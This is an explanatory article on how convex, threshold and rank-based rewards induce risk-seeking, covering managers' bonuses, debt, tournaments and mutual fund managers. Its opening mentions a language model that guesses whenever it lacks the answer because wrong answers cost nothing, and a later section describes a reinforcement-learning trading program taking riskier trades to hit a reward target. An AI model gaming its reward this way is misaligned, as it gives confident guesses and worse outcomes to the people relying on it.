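# Risk-seeking behavior induced by rewarding realized outcomes

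## How a reward for results can favor gambling

Risk-seeking behavior induced by rewarding realized outcomes is gambling that the reward scheme makes worthwhile. A salesperson with a bonus for hitting a quota may chase one large, doubtful order and neglect several small, likely ones. A language model that earns a point for a right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one does best by guessing whenever it lacks the answer. In such cases, the choice that earns the most reward may still be a poor one on average. Economists have studied the problem since at least the 1970s, mostly in corporate finance and managers' pay, and researchers who train computer programs by reward encounter the same mathematics. Some rewards instead favor caution when a bolder choice would do better on average.

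When a choice has several possible outcomes, the *realized outcome* is the one that happens. The *expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *Spread* is how widely the possible outcomes scatter, usually measured by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the expected value, or by its square root, the standard deviation. A *reward rule* turns an outcome into pay, a rank, a prize or a training signal. The *agent*, human or program, makes the choice, and the *evaluator* sets the reward rule. A *risk-neutral* agent cares only about the expected value of its reward, not its spread.

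Suppose an agent can take a safe option that yields 50, or a gamble that yields 80 with probability 0.4 and 20 with probability 0.6. The gamble's expected value is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44. An evaluator who wants the most output over many such choices wants the safe option every time. Whether a risk-neutral agent takes it depends on the reward rule, as these average rewards show:

| Reward rule | Safe option | Gamble | Better for the agent |
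| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear: the outcome itself | 50 | 44 | Safe option |
| Convex: the outcome squared, over 100 | 25 | 28 | Gamble |
| Concave: the square root of the outcome | 7.1 | 6.3 | Safe option |
| Bonus of 100 for reaching 60 | 0 | 40 | Gamble |
| Bonus of 100 for reaching 40 | 100 | 40 | Safe option |

### Straight and curved rewards

A linear reward adds the same amount for every extra unit of outcome, so good and bad luck average out. A salesperson on a flat commission earns too much in lucky months and too little in unlucky ones, but the right amount on average. Paying for realized outcomes therefore does not by itself favor gambling. The problem starts when the reward is not linear. *Contracts for acquiring information* (2021) explains why, for an agent and an evaluator who split the same output. Where the agent's share curves upward, the evaluator's has to curve downward,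 so the agent wants more variation than the evaluator does.

A *convex reward* curves upward, which means that it adds more for a gain than it takes away for an equal loss. Jensen's inequality is the general fact behind its effect: under a convex reward, an uncertain outcome earns on average at least as much as its expected value would earn if it were certain. In symbols, with $X$ for the outcome, $f$ for the reward rule and $E$ for the average,

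$$E[f(X)] \ge f(E[X]).$$

For a linear reward, the two sides are equal. The squared reward in the table makes the effect easy to measure, because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. A certain 44 would earn 19.36. The gamble also averages 44, but its variance of 864 adds 8.64, which brings its average reward to 28. Giving up six units of expected value lowers the agent's reward by 5.64, which is less than the variance adds.

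In *Paying People to Lie* (2003), the economist Michael Jensen gives an example from company budgets. A manager who meets the budget exactly earns a bonus of $12,000 every year. A manager who reaches 80% of budget one year and 120% the next earns bonuses of $10,000 and $20,000, an average of $15,000 for the same total performance. The manager can earn more from these swings even if producing them lowers performance in both years. Jensen says that Chrysler introduced a plan of this type for its dealers in January 2001, and he blames it for an 18% fall in sales that April. One company's sales in a recession year are weak evidence, though, and Jensen concedes that he knows of no high-quality estimates of what such schemes cost overall.

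Jensen's manager can get this effect without gambling, by moving orders from one year to another. The arithmetic is the same, except that the share of years at each level of performance replaces the probability.

A *concave reward* curves downward, so it takes away more for a loss than it adds for an equal gain. Jensen's inequality then reverses, and spread lowers the average reward. This can be wasteful too. Under the square-root rule in the table, the agent would choose a certain 40 over the gamble, which averages 44.

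### Where the bar stands

A *threshold reward* gives a fixed amount for any result that reaches a set bar and nothing for results below it. With the bar at 60, the gamble earns the reward 40% of the time and the safe option never does. With the bar at 40, the safe option always earns it, while the gamble still does so only 40% of the time. The agent, its options and its attitude to risk are the same in both cases, so whether it gambles depends on where the bar is set.

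An evaluator might well set the bar at 60 to increase output. If a hundred agents respond by gambling, they produce about 4,400 units instead of the 5,000 they would have produced by choosing safely. About forty of them earn a bonus, each with a result of 80, which no careful agent could match. Someone who looked only at those forty would conclude that the bonus had increased output.

Gaba and Kalra (1999) apply the point to sales forces in *Risk Behavior in Response to Quotas and Contests*. Earlier work on sales pay had mostly studied how hard representatives would work. Gaba and Kalra treat the amount of risk as a separate decision, and conclude that high quotas may push representatives toward high-risk prospects and low quotas toward low-risk ones. A firm that wants less gambling could therefore lower the quota. Prizes for rank also set a threshold that depends on the other contestants'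 results. According to *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, a contestant benefits from more variable results when fewer than half the contestants win, and from less variable results when more than half do.

Bonus plans often combine several of these shapes. In the typical executive plan that Jensen describes, the bonus is zero below about 80% of budget, jumps at that point, and then rises with performance until about 120%. A manager heading for 75% has little to lose from a gamble and could gain a bonus. At 120%, a manager has reason to avoid risk, because better results would not increase the bonus but worse results would reduce it.

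Biologists apply the same reasoning to animals that must find enough food to survive the night. Their "energy budget rule" predicts that a starving forager should accept risk, because a small, reliable meal is not enough to keep it alive. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* reports that rats spent less time in risky patches than in steady ones when travel between patches was short, and equal time in both when travel was long and food was therefore harder to get. This partly matches the rule, since scarcer food removed the rats' caution but did not make them seek risk. The wider evidence for the rule is mixed.

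### Three conditions for harmful gambling

A reward for results leads to harmful gambling when three conditions hold together:

1. The reward is not linear in the outcome, and it bends or jumps in such a way that extra spread raises the average reward.
2. The agent can choose its spread.
3. The evaluator does not observe that spread or charge for it.

Jensen's account of budgets includes all three conditions. He attributes the trouble to kinks and curves in the pay schedule, adds that they do little damage where managers have few ways to shift their results, and notes that direct monitoring is often difficult because the managers hold the knowledge it would require. He proposes removing the first condition by making pay a linear function of results.

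*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) examines the case where the second condition holds without limit. The agent puts in effort, privately sees where its output is heading, and can then add any noise that leaves the average unchanged, at no cost. Suppose there is a bonus for reaching 60, as before, and the worst possible outcome is zero. An agent heading for 50 would miss the bonus, but it can switch to a gamble that yields 60 with probability 5/6 and zero otherwise, which still has an expected value of 50. An agent heading for 30 can get the bonus half the time in the same way.

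The agent has in effect replaced the step with a ramp, on which each unit of output up to 60 is worth one sixtieth of the bonus. The evaluator could have offered the ramp in the first place, which would have given the same incentive to work with no noise in the output. Barron and colleagues prove in general that an evaluator who does not like risk can do at least as well by offering a concave contract that already includes whatever the agent could gain by gambling. If the agent is risk-neutral and its possible losses are limited, a linear contract is the best available.

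The worse the possible losses, the more often an agent can win the bonus by gambling without lowering its expected value. If losses could reach −540, the agent heading for 50 could win the bonus 59 times in 60 and still have an expected value of 50. Such an agent would look dependable for years. Barron and colleagues cite a suggestion that poor incentives led the insurer American International Group to take on a massive risk of rare losses before the 2008 financial crisis, while its earnings appeared stable. They also show that motivating effort without encouraging gambling costs the evaluator more when the possible losses are worse.

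The third condition concerns the agent's costs. When creating spread is expensive for the agent, the evaluator can safely offer somewhat convex pay, provided the curve is gentle enough that the gain from a gamble never exceeds its cost. Under the squared reward in the table, a charge of one hundredth of the variance would reduce the gamble's average reward by 8.64 to 19.36, below the safe option's 25. In the model of Barron and colleagues, the agent incurs this cost in arranging the gamble. A fee charged by the evaluator would work the same way, but the evaluator would have to measure the spread, which is often difficult.

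All these calculations assume a risk-neutral agent. Most people dislike large swings in income, so a mildly convex bonus may not be enough to make them gamble. The value that the agent puts on its pay has to be convex in the results, and the pay schedule alone is not enough to determine whether it is.

### Spread that costs expected value and spread that does not

The agent in the ramp example added spread while keeping the expected value at 50, whereas the agent who took the first gamble gave up six units of expected value. Jensen and Meckling (1976) separated these two cases in their theory of the firm, where the agent is an owner who runs a company partly on borrowed money. They compared the owner to someone playing poker mostly with money borrowed at a fixed interest rate. The player keeps most of the winnings from a successful bet, but the lender bears most of the loss from a failed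 one.

Suppose the owner owes a lender 40 and can repay it only from what the company earns. The safe option yields 50, so the lender gets 40 and the owner keeps 10. If the owner switches to a gamble that yields 80 or 20 with equal chances, the average yield is still 50. But the owner now keeps 40 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 20, while the lender's average falls to 30. The gamble therefore shifts an average of 10 from the lender to the owner.

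With the original gamble, at probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the owner receives 16 on average and the lender 28. The owner is still better off by 6 than with the safe option, but the lender is worse off by 12, so together they lose 6. Jensen and Meckling count only this combined loss as a real cost of the arrangement. They add that a lender who expects the switch would hand over only 28 for the promise of 40 (leaving interest aside). The loss of 6 would then fall on the owner, who would have done better to find a believable way of promising the safe option.

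Higher spread in outcomes after a change in rewards suggests *risk shifting*, meaning a change of spread in response to the reward rule rather than to new opportunities, but it does not establish that anyone gave up expected value. Establishing that requires an estimate of what the agent's other options would have yielded on average, which researchers often cannot get from data on realized outcomes.

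### Agents that learn from reward

Some of the agents in later sections are computer programs trained by *reinforcement learning*. Such a program observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) defines the standard goal as maximizing the expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less, and gives the example of a trading program that learns from its realized profits.

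An agent with that goal is risk-neutral about reward, so the reward rule determines how it treats variation in outcomes. If the trading program's reward is its profit, more variation around the same average profit doesn't raise its expected reward. If its programmer instead gives it one point for every day that closes above a profit target, a program that would otherwise fall just short of the target can earn more points by making riskier trades, even if they lower its average profit.

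## Contests in which the players choose their own risk

A promotion, a research prize or the top place in a sales ranking goes to whoever does better than the others. Economists call a contest a *rank-order tournament* if its prizes depend only on the order of the results. The result a player needs to win therefore changes when the rivals work harder or take more risk.

### Effort when luck is fixed

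The standard model comes from Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. Two workers compete, and the one with the higher output gets the larger of two prizes. Output is effort plus luck. Suppose that each worker's luck follows a bell-shaped normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, independently of the other's. The difference between the two workers' luck then has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If both exert the same effort, each wins half the time, and a little extra effort raises a worker's chance of winning at a rate of $1/(2\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$ per unit. A worker keeps adding effort until the cost of a little more equals the prize money it can be expected to bring in:

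$$c'(e) = \frac{W}{2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

Here $W$ is the gap between the two prizes and $c'(e)$ is the marginal cost of effort. If effort $e$ costs $e^2/2$, the marginal cost is simply $e$. A prize gap of 10 then produces an effort of 2.82 when $\sigma$ is 1, but only 0.94 when $\sigma$ is 3. The more the result depends on luck, the less a worker gains by trying. (The formula needs a certain amount of luck. At $\sigma = 0.5$ it would call for an effort of 5.64, which costs 15.9, and a worker would do better to give up.)

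An employer who knows $\sigma$ can correct for it by adjusting the prize gap. Suppose a unit of output is worth 1, so that a piece rate of 1 per unit would make each worker choose an effort of 1. A tournament produces the same effort with a prize gap of 3.54 if $\sigma$ is 1, or 10.6 if $\sigma$ is 3. Lazear and Rosen prove in general that for risk-neutral workers, pay by rank can be as efficient as pay by output. But the correction only works if the workers can't change $\sigma$.

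### When players also choose the spread

In *Tournament rewards and risk taking* (Hvide, 2000), two equal players first choose how variable their output will be, then see each other's choice, and then decide how hard to work. They choose high risk and low effort.

The numbers above show why. With a prize gap of 10 and $\sigma = 1$, each player can expect 5 more than the losing prize, but the effort costs 3.98, which leaves 1.02. If one player switches to $\sigma = 3$, effort affects the result less, so both reduce their effort level to 1.26. Each still wins half the time but now keeps 4.20. The other player gains by switching too, which lowers the effort level to 0.94 and raises what each keeps to 4.56. The players gamble because it gives both of them less reason to work hard, not because it helps them win more often. Kräkel (2007), in *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with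 Risk Averse Players*, compares this to an implicit agreement to take it easy.

The gambles are fair, meaning that they don't change average output for a given level of effort. Expected output still falls by two thirds, while the organizer pays the same prizes.

Hvide's remedy is to give the prize to the player with the most moderate output, for example the one who lands closer to a set target. A wide spread then reduces a player's chance of winning. If both players' average output is exactly on target, one with $\sigma = 3$ lands closer than a rival with $\sigma = 1$ only 20% of the time. The target must be somewhat above what the players would otherwise produce, because a player already on target gains nothing by working harder. Hvide suggests that rewarding moderation in this way may help explain puzzling workplace norms that promote mediocrity.

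The fall in effort depends on the players being evenly matched and knowing it. If one player has a head start of 3 units and the prize gap is still 10, the contest is nearly decided in advance at $\sigma = 1$, and each player's effort is 0.30. At $\sigma = 3$ the trailing player has a real chance, and each player's effort rises to 0.73. Kräkel finds the same pattern when the players differ in how much they value winning. Extra risk raises effort if their efforts would otherwise be far apart and lowers it if they would be close.

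In *Less Risk, More Effort*, Jacober and Santos-Pinto study players who each overrate their own ability. A player who expects to be ahead wants luck to play a small part, so strong overconfidence can lead both players to choose low risk. In the running example, two equal players who each believe they have a lead of 1.5 units both prefer $\sigma = 1$ to $\sigma = 3$, and their effort is 1.61 instead of 0.94. If they believe their lead is very large, though, they see little reason to work.

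### Leaders and trailers

Jacober and Santos-Pinto credit Bronars, in 1986, with the first analysis of tournaments in which risk is a deliberate choice. Bronars's players move in sequence, and the one who is behind tends to take high risks to catch up, while the one in front prefers low risk. Suppose that a player trails by one unit and that the leader stands still. If the trailing player's remaining output has an average of zero and a normal spread, its chance of winning is:

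| Standard deviation of the trailing player's output | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 30.9% |

The trailing player would even accept a lower average output in exchange for more spread. If increasing its spread from 0.5 to 2 lowered its average output by a full unit, it would still win 15.9% of the time, about seven times as often as before. The switch improves its chance of winning as long as the drop in average output is less than 3 units. An organizer who cares about total output is worse off when the player makes this trade.

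A leader, by contrast, gains by reducing risk. Against a trailing player with a standard deviation of 1, a leader who takes no risk wins 84.1% of the time, while a leader who adds an independent gamble with a standard deviation of 2 wins 67.3% of the time. Cutting risk to protect a lead is called *locking in*. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, extend the advice for trailing players to contestants who are weak because of low ability or a handicap, and find that a contestant in a middling position sometimes does best with an intermediate amount of risk. With more than two rivals, the leader may need a comfortable margin before locking in is worthwhile, according to *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024).

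### How many players win

In *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler give a one-half rule for contests in which nobody is ahead. More variable results improve a contestant's chance of winning if fewer than half the field wins, and reduce it if more than half does. For example, suppose a large field of equal contestants has normally distributed results with a standard deviation of 1. If the top 20% win, the cutoff is 0.84 above the average. If one contestant doubles their standard deviation, their chance of winning rises from 20% to 34%, and if they halve it, the chance falls to 5%. If the top 80% win, the cutoff is 0.84 below the average, so doubling the standard deviation lowers the chance from 80% to 66% and halving it raises the chance to 95%.

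These gains last only while the other contestants keep their spread unchanged. Once everyone in the first contest has doubled its spread, the bar for winning rises to 1.68 and each contestant again has a 20% chance of winning. A contestant that returned to the old spread alone would lower its chance. Everyone should therefore end up taking the maximum risk if fewer than half win, and the minimum risk if more than half do.

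The rule assumes that players can only widen or narrow a symmetric distribution. If gambles can be asymmetric, the standard deviation alone is not enough to predict who wins. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) found this in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* while examining the conjecture that risk-takers should take over a population in which only the winner of a contest reproduces. In their main model, individuals meet in random groups, the one with the highest outcome has all the group's offspring, and the offspring inherit its choice of gamble.

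In groups of two the conjecture can fail. A gamble that yields 1.5 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise has the same average as a certain outcome of 1. The gamble wins two thirds of its meetings with the certain outcome, so gamblers become more common. A wilder gamble, which yields 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise, also averages 1 but wins only a third of its meetings, so the cautious type becomes more common instead. A pairwise contest rewards the type that wins more often, however small the margin, and a wider spread of outcomes doesn't guarantee more wins.

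The conjecture holds up better in large groups. The winning result will nearly always be a very high one, so selection favors the choice most likely to produce the very highest outcomes, a property Dekel and Scotchmer call tail dominance. This can happen even when that choice has a lower average. If the wilder gamble's bad outcome is lowered from 0.25 to 0, its average is only 0.83, but a lone gambler among nine cautious players still wins a third of the time, compared with an equal share of a tenth. Gamblers keep winning more than their share however common they become, so evolution in this setting would favor a choice that gives up a sixth of the expected value. Dekel and Scotchmer describe the evidence they found that something like this shaped human tastes as at best indirect, and their results are weaker if the whole population competes in one contest.

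### Choosing the whole distribution

In *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024), each of $n$ equal players can choose any probability distribution of results that has a fixed average $m$ and no result below zero. Gambling therefore doesn't change a player's expected value.

Suppose first that only the best result wins a prize. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a given rival's result is at most $x$. A player whose result is $x$ beats all $n-1$ rivals with probability $F(x)^{n-1}$. In equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, this probability must rise linearly from zero at $x=0$ to one at the highest result anyone aims for. If it fell below a straight line between two results, a player could do better by gambling between them, and if it rose above the line, a player could do better by replacing that gamble with a result in between.

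Along a straight line that reaches one at $\bar{x}$, a player with an average result of $m$ wins with probability $m/\bar{x}$. Since the players are all alike, each must win with probability $1/n$. So $\bar{x} = nm$, and

$$F(x)^{n-1} = \frac{x}{nm}, \qquad F(x) = \left(\frac{x}{nm}\right)^{1/(n-1)} \quad \text{for } 0 \le x \le nm.$$

With two players, every result between 0 and $2m$ is equally likely, and the standard deviation is $0.58m$. With ten players, results range up to $10m$, the standard deviation is about $2.07m$, and the median is only about $0.02m$. More than half the time a player produces almost nothing, and about 7% of the time it produces more than five times the average.

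In a ten-player contest where everyone wins except the player in last place, players still take some risk, although the one-half rule predicts none. If all ten scored exactly $m$, one of them could avoid last place more often than the rest by accepting a small chance of scoring zero in exchange for scoring slightly above $m$ the rest of the time. In equilibrium, players mostly score a little above $m$ and occasionally score far below it. The standard deviation is $0.23m$, about a ninth of what it is when only one player wins. For contests with identical winning prizes, the one-half threshold in this model still determines the direction of the long tail. Players choose a small chance of a great success when fewer than half of them win, and a small chance of a disaster when more than half win.

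The prizes in between also matter, but only through how far each one exceeds the lowest. Organizers who try to reduce risk-taking by making the prizes more equal can therefore increase it. With four players and prizes of 1, 2, 3 and 4, moving 0.75 from the top prize to the bottom one raises the standard deviation of results from $0.58m$ to $0.64m$, because finishing last is less of a penalty. Punishing last place reduces risk-taking in the model as long as the other prizes differ, but extending the same punishment to the players just above last place brings some of the risk back.

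### Effort again, with a floor under the results

The floor at zero also changes Hvide's conclusion. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2022), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, let players choose their effort as well, and then add any fair gamble that cannot push output below zero. Each player's average result is now its effort. Because a player's chance of winning rises in a straight line with its result, no gamble can make up for a low average, and effort pays again. For a single prize $V$ and a marginal cost that rises with effort, Kim and colleagues' condition is

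$$e\,c'(e) = \frac{V}{n}.$$

With a prize of 10, two players and the same cost of $e^2/2$ as before, effort is 2.24. In Hvide's version, a player can always make up for low effort with more spread, because nothing limits how bad the bad outcomes get. If spread has no upper limit, even a player who makes no effort can bring their chance of winning close to one half.

Free gambling can even raise effort compared with a contest that has no luck in it. Where the highest effort always wins, players vary their effort at random to stay unpredictable, which is wasteful if each extra unit of effort is harder to supply than the last. Gambling with the output lets them keep effort steady. In this example, the contest without luck draws more effort from two players, an average of 2.98 each. The gambling contest draws more from six players on, and with ten it averages 1.00 against 0.81. Kim and colleagues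 offer this as a reason why hard work and heavy risk-taking coexist in research and finance.

The right model depends on the setting. A floor is often realistic, since a fund cannot lose more than all its money and an exam mark cannot go below zero. But a very low floor does little to limit risk-taking, as the previous section's case of rare, huge losses suggests.

### A test with a distribution builder

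Fang and colleagues tested their predictions on 336 students at Wuhan University in early 2023. Each student built a whole distribution on a screen by placing 100 markers, each worth one percentage point of probability, on the whole numbers from 0 to 50. A marker on 20 used 20 points of a 900-point budget, so the average result could be at most 9. A student who wanted no risk could put all 100 markers on 9. In most experiments of this kind, people choose only how wide a symmetric distribution is, or how much weight to put on a risky option.

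The students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of two, four or six. After each round the computer drew a result from every student's distribution and ranked the group. One round chosen at random determined the pay. There were seven sets of prizes, and each student saw only one.

| Players and prizes, lowest first | Predicted standard deviation | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four: 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
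| Four: 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Four: 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Four: 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Four: 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Two: 10, 370 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Six: 10, 10, 10, 370, 370, 370 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

In the five four-player contests, students spread their results more widely when more of the money went to the top, as predicted, although the differences between two pairs of neighboring contests in this order were not statistically significant. Adding two players without adding a winning prize raised the average standard deviation from 6.2 to 9.2, also as predicted. The skew of the distributions changed in the predicted direction too, but students in the four-player winner-take-all contest produced a much less pronounced upper tail than the theory predicts.

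The model's prediction about scale failed. Merging three two-player contests into one with six players and three winners should have increased the spread, even though half the players still win. The observed spread was slightly smaller, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.586). Fang and colleagues point out that students in the larger contest did avoid the middle a little more, as predicted. But those in the two-player contest put twice as much probability on results above the theoretical maximum, which widened their spread.

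This experiment is strong evidence that prizes for rank change how much risk people take. The experimenters assigned the prizes, and the chosen distributions were fully visible, so nobody had to infer risk from a few results. The design could not show whether people would sacrifice expected value for spread, because every distribution that used the full budget had the same expected value. Students could lose expected value only by leaving part of the budget unspent, which they did in 619 of 6,720 distributions, mostly by a few points.

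### When the organizer wants the gambling

In many contests the organizer uses only the best entry. A city that holds a competition for a bridge, for example, will build one design. If ten players each have an average of $m$, the best entry is worth $m$ when they all play safe and $5.26m$ on average in the winner-take-all equilibrium. Even if gambling halved the players' expected results, the best entry would still average $2.63m$. Giving up expected value for spread is therefore harmful only if someone needs the average result to be high.

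Fang and colleagues state that, in general, extra spread helps if the social value is convex in each contestant's result, as it is when only the best design counts or when an anthology prints only the best few poems. It hurts if the value is concave, as it is for investors who dislike risk. The same reasoning applies to the number of competitors. In a design contest, newcomers add attempts and also lead everyone to try bolder ones. Among money managers, the added risk-taking is a reason to limit entry.

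A later version of *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) uses the example of the Rainhill Trials, a contest that the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held in 1829 to find the best locomotive. *Cycloped* was predictable because a horse powered it. *Novelty* might have been extraordinarily powerful or failed completely. *Rocket*, a steam locomotive that combined several recent innovations, won. In the paper's theory, if players can't choose their risk and each unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, giving the whole budget to the winner produces the least effort of any division of prizes. If players can choose their risk and output can't fall below zero, the division doesn't affect average effort, even when effort becomes more burdensome in the same way. An organizer who wants bold designs can then concentrate the money on first place without reducing average effort.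 An organizer who values output but dislikes variation still has a reason to share the prizes.

*Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) shows that when a contest is meant to find the best person, a stronger field can make it less likely that an able contestant wins. In one case of the model, two contestants come from a pool of able and weak candidates, and neither knows which kind the other is. If both play safe, an able contestant always beats a weak one, and two of the same kind have even chances. Against a rival who plays safe, a weak contestant who gambles wins 30% of the time, and an able one who gambles wins 50% of the time.

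When two contestants are drawn from a pool that is 35% able, a weak contestant who plays safe wins 32.5% of the time, always against another weak one. That is better than gambling, so everyone plays safe, and an able contestant wins whenever there is one, which is 57.8% of the time. If the able share rises to 45%, safe play gives a weak contestant only a 27.5% chance of winning. The weak contestants therefore gamble, which gives them a 30% chance of beating an able rival who plays safe. The chance that an able contestant wins falls to 54.9%, even though the pool has improved. Adding a third contestant can have a similar effect. Hvide and Kristiansen apply these results to research tournaments in which the winning firm will also make the product.

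## Mutual fund managers at mid-year

A mutual fund pools money from many investors, and its manager decides which stocks or bonds to buy with it. Funds regularly disclose their returns and holdings, so economists can track how a manager's risk-taking changes as the fund's returns rise or fall relative to those of its rivals.

### Why the calendar year works as a contest

Investors choose funds mainly on past performance. Successful funds attract most of the new money, while unsuccessful ones tend to stay about the same size. Keith Brown and Laura Starks describe this pattern in strategy+business' *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, and say the annual fee is usually 0.25% to 0.60% of the assets a fund manages. The fee is linear in assets, but if assets respond more to good results than to bad ones, the fund company's income is convex in performance.

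In the data used in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, by Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, funds in the top 5% of their category grew by nearly 12% over the following year from new money alone. An annual fee of 0.5% on $1 billion in assets brings in $5 million, and growth of 12% would add $600,000.

The manager's pay often depends on rank too. In a typical scheme that Brown and Starks describe, a manager who finishes the year in the top quarter of similar funds earns a bonus of 100% of salary, one in the next quarter earns 50%, and one in the bottom half earns nothing. Suppose a manager is certain to finish just below the median. A gamble that gave the fund an equal chance of landing in each quarter would raise the manager's average bonus from zero to 37.5% of salary.

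The contest conventionally runs from January to December. Basak and Makarov (2010), in *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, note that many popular fund rankings appear around the end of the year, when households use them to choose funds. A manager can see the fund's rank partway through the year (its *interim rank*) and still have time to change the portfolio.

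### Mid-year losers and winners

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested whether managers who are behind at mid-year raise their risk more than managers who are ahead. They used data on 334 growth-oriented US funds from 1976 to 1991 and treated each year from 1980 on as a separate contest. They measured risk by volatility, the standard deviation of a fund's returns, and divided each fund's volatility in the later part of each year by its volatility in the earlier part.

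They called a fund a loser if its return up to mid-year was below the median, and a winner if it was above. They then split the funds again at the median volatility ratio. If interim rank has no bearing on risk, each of the four combinations should contain 25% of the funds. From 1989 to 1991, losers with a high ratio made up 31.22%, according to Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2001), in *On the Empirical Evidence of Mutual Fund Strategic Risk Taking*. Because both splits are at the median, that figure determines the other three:

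| Share of all funds, 1989–1991 | High volatility ratio | Low volatility ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-year losers | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Mid-year winners | 18.8% | 31.2% |

About 62% of the losers had a high ratio, compared with 38% of the winners. This pattern was missing in 1980–1982, when losers with a high ratio made up only 22.43% of all funds. The result for the whole period comes from its last six years. Brown and colleagues link the change to the growth of the industry and to investors' closer attention to performance.

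The table shows only whether each fund's ratio was above or below the median, so a fund barely above it counts the same as one that doubled its volatility. The table also can't distinguish losers who raised their risk from winners who cut theirs, since either would put more losers in the high-ratio column.

*Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1995) estimates how new money responds to a fund's annual return, then uses the shape of that curve to work out when taking more risk would raise a fund's expected inflows, given its return so far that year. The paper compares the stocks that funds held in September with those they held in December, and finds that the changes in risk matched these incentives. The approach also allows for gambling by some winners, since the manager of a fund well ahead of its peers may want to reach a published list of top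 performers.

### How the measurements can mislead

Half a year contains only about six monthly returns, too few to estimate volatility precisely. If returns are normally distributed, the typical error of an estimate is about 32% with six monthly returns and about 6% with 125 daily returns. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, therefore repeated the test with daily data on 230 funds from 1985 to 1995. He found the same pattern as Brown and colleagues when he combined the daily returns into monthly ones, but not when he used the daily returns directly.

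Busse attributes the difference to correlation between one day's return and the next. If a gain today makes a gain tomorrow a little more likely, monthly returns vary more than the daily figures imply. A correlation of 0.1 between neighboring days would make monthly volatility about 9% higher. If that correlation changes between the two halves of the year, the monthly ratio changes even if the manager hasn't changed the portfolio.

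Goriaev and colleagues raise a separate objection, which is that funds are not independent of one another. The standard significance test for the table of winners and losers uses the statistic

$$Q = 16N(f - 0.25)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of funds and $f$ is the share that are losers with a high ratio. With 334 funds and a share of 28%, $Q$ is 4.81, and a result that far from 25% would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. But many funds hold similar stocks. If the 334 funds behaved like only 50 independent ones, $Q$ would be 0.72, and chance would produce such a result about 40% of the time.

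They assembled returns for 811 growth funds from 1976 to 1994 and simulated each year 10,000 times, keeping the correlations between funds but leaving out any response by managers to their rank. Under the standard test, losers were significantly more likely to have a high ratio in each of the five years from 1987 to 1991, and significantly less likely in four other years. When judged against the simulations, only 1991 was significant, and chance alone would produce about one such year in nineteen. The simulations greatly weaken the original evidence, but they do not show that managers ignore their rank.

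The test also has what Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, calls a sorting bias. Sorting funds by return also tends to sort them by risk, and unusually high or low risk tends to revert to normal. Suppose 100 funds all have a normal volatility of 18%. In the first half of the year, 50 happen to run at 20% and the other 50 at 16%. The market rises, which favors the riskier funds, so the winners are 35 riskier funds and 15 less risky ones. The losers are the other 15 riskier funds and 35 less risky ones.

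In the second half, all 100 funds return to 18%. The riskier funds have a ratio of 18/20, or 0.90, and the less risky ones have a ratio of 18/16, or about 1.13. Losers with a high ratio make up 35% of the total, an even stronger result than in 1989–1991, though no manager reacted to interim rank. If the market had fallen instead, the riskier funds would have done worse and the share could have been 15%. The bias can make losers seem to gamble in one year and winners in another, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed.

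After correcting for this bias, Schwarz still finds that managers who are behind at mid-year raise their risk, whether the market rose or fell in the first half. *A note on sorting bias correction in regression-based mutual fund tournament tests* (Karoui and Meier, 2015) shows that a simpler correction, including each fund's first-half volatility in the regression, removes most of the bias. Some early regression studies, including Chevalier and Ellison's, had already done this, but their results still depended on how they measured risk. Funds that were ahead appeared to raise their risk when the studies used monthly returns, but this relationship reversed when they used the past volatility of the stocks each fund held.

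### Whether investors' money favors the top

In *Mutual fund risk and market share-adjusted fund flows*, Spiegel and Zhang (2013) dispute that flows respond more steeply to good performance than to bad. Researchers usually divide a fund's net new money by its assets and analyze all funds together. This can produce a curve even if every fund's response is a straight line.

Pooling funds whose flows respond differently to performance can make the reward look convex even when no individual fund faces a convex reward. Suppose one type of fund gains or loses 2% of its assets in flows for each point of performance above or below average, while another type gains or loses 0.5%. If the responsive type makes up 80% of the funds that finish ten points above average, but only 20% of those that finish ten points below, the top group gains 17% on average and the bottom group loses 8%. Spiegel and Zhang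 find that the convexity largely disappears once they allow for such differences, and that it is absent when they measure flows by market share. The 12% growth of top funds in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* is a percentage of assets, so the same doubt applies to that study's curve, although the study compares funds within the same category and year.

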